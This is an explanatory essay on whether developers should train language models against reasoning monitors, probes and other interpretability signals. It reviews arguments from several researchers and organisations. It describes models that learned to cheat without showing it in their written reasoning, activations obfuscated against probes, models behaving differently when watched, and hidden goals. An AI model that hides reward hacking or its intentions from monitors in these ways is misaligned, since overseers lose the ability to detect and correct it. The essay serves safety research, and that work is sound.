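Of the three ways a label could fail, training is the one developers control most, and they disagree about how to use that control. *The Most Forbidden Technique* (Mowshowitz, 2025) argues that they should train only on a model's final output, never on its reasoning or on anything an interpretability tool reveals, because they need the tool to detect misbehavior and training on it teaches the model to defeat it. It quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, who argued in 2022 that optimizing against a detector of unaligned thoughts produces partly more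 aligned thoughts and partly unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect.

Mowshowitz's post cites an OpenAI experiment on written reasoning, which only partly supports the rule. At low levels of training, adding a monitor of the reasoning to the reward produced a more capable model that didn't cheat any more than before. The model learned to cheat without showing it only with further training. Mowshowitz also argues that any use of a monitor's findings that affects a model applies some of the same pressure. Read strictly, this would rule out what Anthropic did when it repaired a faulty training task that a "reward hacking" label had revealed. A label is of little use to developers if they can never act on it. A workable rule therefore has to allow some pressure, and the disagreement is partly about how much.

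Nanda doesn't know whether training on internals would benefit frontier models, but thinks researchers should find out. All training optimizes some stand-in for good behaviour, and he sees no fundamental reason to allow this for outputs but forbid it for internals. Some qualities may also be easier to specify using a model's internals, such as whether it acted for the right reasons or only because it knew it was being watched. Intention labels are supposed to describe these qualities, so this is where training on internals would be most useful and a misleading label would do the most harm.

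A commenter on Nanda's post objects that a developer who trains on behaviour can still check the model's reasoning and then its activations, but one who trains on activations has nothing further back to check. The absence of bad signs may then only mean that the activations are obfuscated. Nanda answers that there are several ways to check internals. Nonlinear probes or activation oracles may still work if linear probes stop working, and a probe for one concept may survive training against a probe for another. This answer is weaker the more strongly the failures of different tools are correlated, which researchers have only begun to measure.

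Mowshowitz also worries that companies will assume a method doesn't cause obfuscation until someone shows that it does, and will use it wherever it helps. Nanda thinks other researchers could easily test for this. He adds that a test would also have to show either that the method had failed to improve behaviour or that the damaged tool was important. He considers the tool's importance unsettled, because he trusts no existing lie detector and sees the use of interpretability in system cards as experimental. If he is right, developers would lose less by training on intention labels than Mowshowitz fears, but they also have less reason to be reassured by those labels now.

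Nanda is more worried about retraining the probe every hundred steps or so while continuing to train the model against it. Unlike training against a frozen probe, this closes off each new direction in turn and pushes the model toward representing the concept in a way no probe can read. Refitting the probe, which is the best reply to silencing, would then no longer find the information even though it still existed. The evidence so far is slight and doesn't clearly support him. According to the Aether review, the coding study found that periodic retraining made no substantial difference to how honest the models became.

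Byrnes agrees with Mowshowitz about language models and thinks such training is almost certainly a very bad idea for them, but he defends an exception for a different design. He argues that the human brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them in different ways. For example, believing that a friend is suffering triggers sympathy, and the resulting reward changes what the person wants without directly changing the belief. In such a system, a detector that read only beliefs could feed into the reward without creating direct pressure to hide those beliefs. Language models don't have this separation, so the exception doesn't apply to their feature labels.

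Other defenders set conditions for existing models. The Aether review endorses a rule from Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who writes about AI forecasts and safety. Under this rule, developers may train on some measures of alignment, but must keep others for checking the result and never train on anything similar to those. The review adds that developers need to know how strongly the two sets are correlated. It would limit training on written reasoning more strictly than training on activations, partly because people read the reasoning directly and partly because developers can always fit new probes on other layers and data. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise recommended in January 2026 that developers prefer, all else equal, not to train written reasoning to "look nice".

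*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* (2025) proposes a different condition. It argues that developers should evaluate a version of the model saved before any training on interpretability signals, trust the later version no more than that one, and publish both. This is meant to address a repeated cycle in which training removes the misbehaviour that a tool detects and further training for capabilities produces new misbehaviour, until only the undetectable kinds remain. For an intention label, the proposal would at least preserve a version that hasn't been trained against the label, but evaluating that version would not reveal a goal that the model acquired afterwards.

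*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) weighs both sides and leans towards using some stand-ins for good behaviour in training, perhaps many, while reserving others for evaluation. It also describes a far-reaching version of the opposing view, held by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who objects even to training on human judgments of a model's outputs because this too rewards bad behaviour that looks good. His view is consistent, but it would rule out most of the methods companies now use to make their models helpful and honest.

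Goodfire would train with one set of tools and test with another. Tools used in training have to take little time and computing power, while a test before release can take much more, so the company would use activation oracles and model-investigating AI agents only in the test. It calls all such solutions hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before being used on a frontier model. It also wants to shape what a model learns from each example by breaking the update into labelled parts and choosing which to keep.

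A reply in the forum thread *Goodfire and training on interpretability* (2026) argues that this would work only if developers knew every part and interpreted it correctly. Otherwise the selection pressure shifts to the parts they don't understand. Goodfire concedes a similar problem with the simplest version of its method. If fitting the training data requires a concept, removing an SAE feature's direction from the updates will eventually fail, because the model finds a new way to express the concept. Goodfire says that other algorithms avoid this problem by not opposing what the model learns from the data, and that training did not circumvent them in its experiments. Those experiments covered problems such as hallucination, where a web search can show whether a claim is false. A similar success with an intention label would be much harder to confirm, because nobody can look up whether a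 model has a hidden goal.
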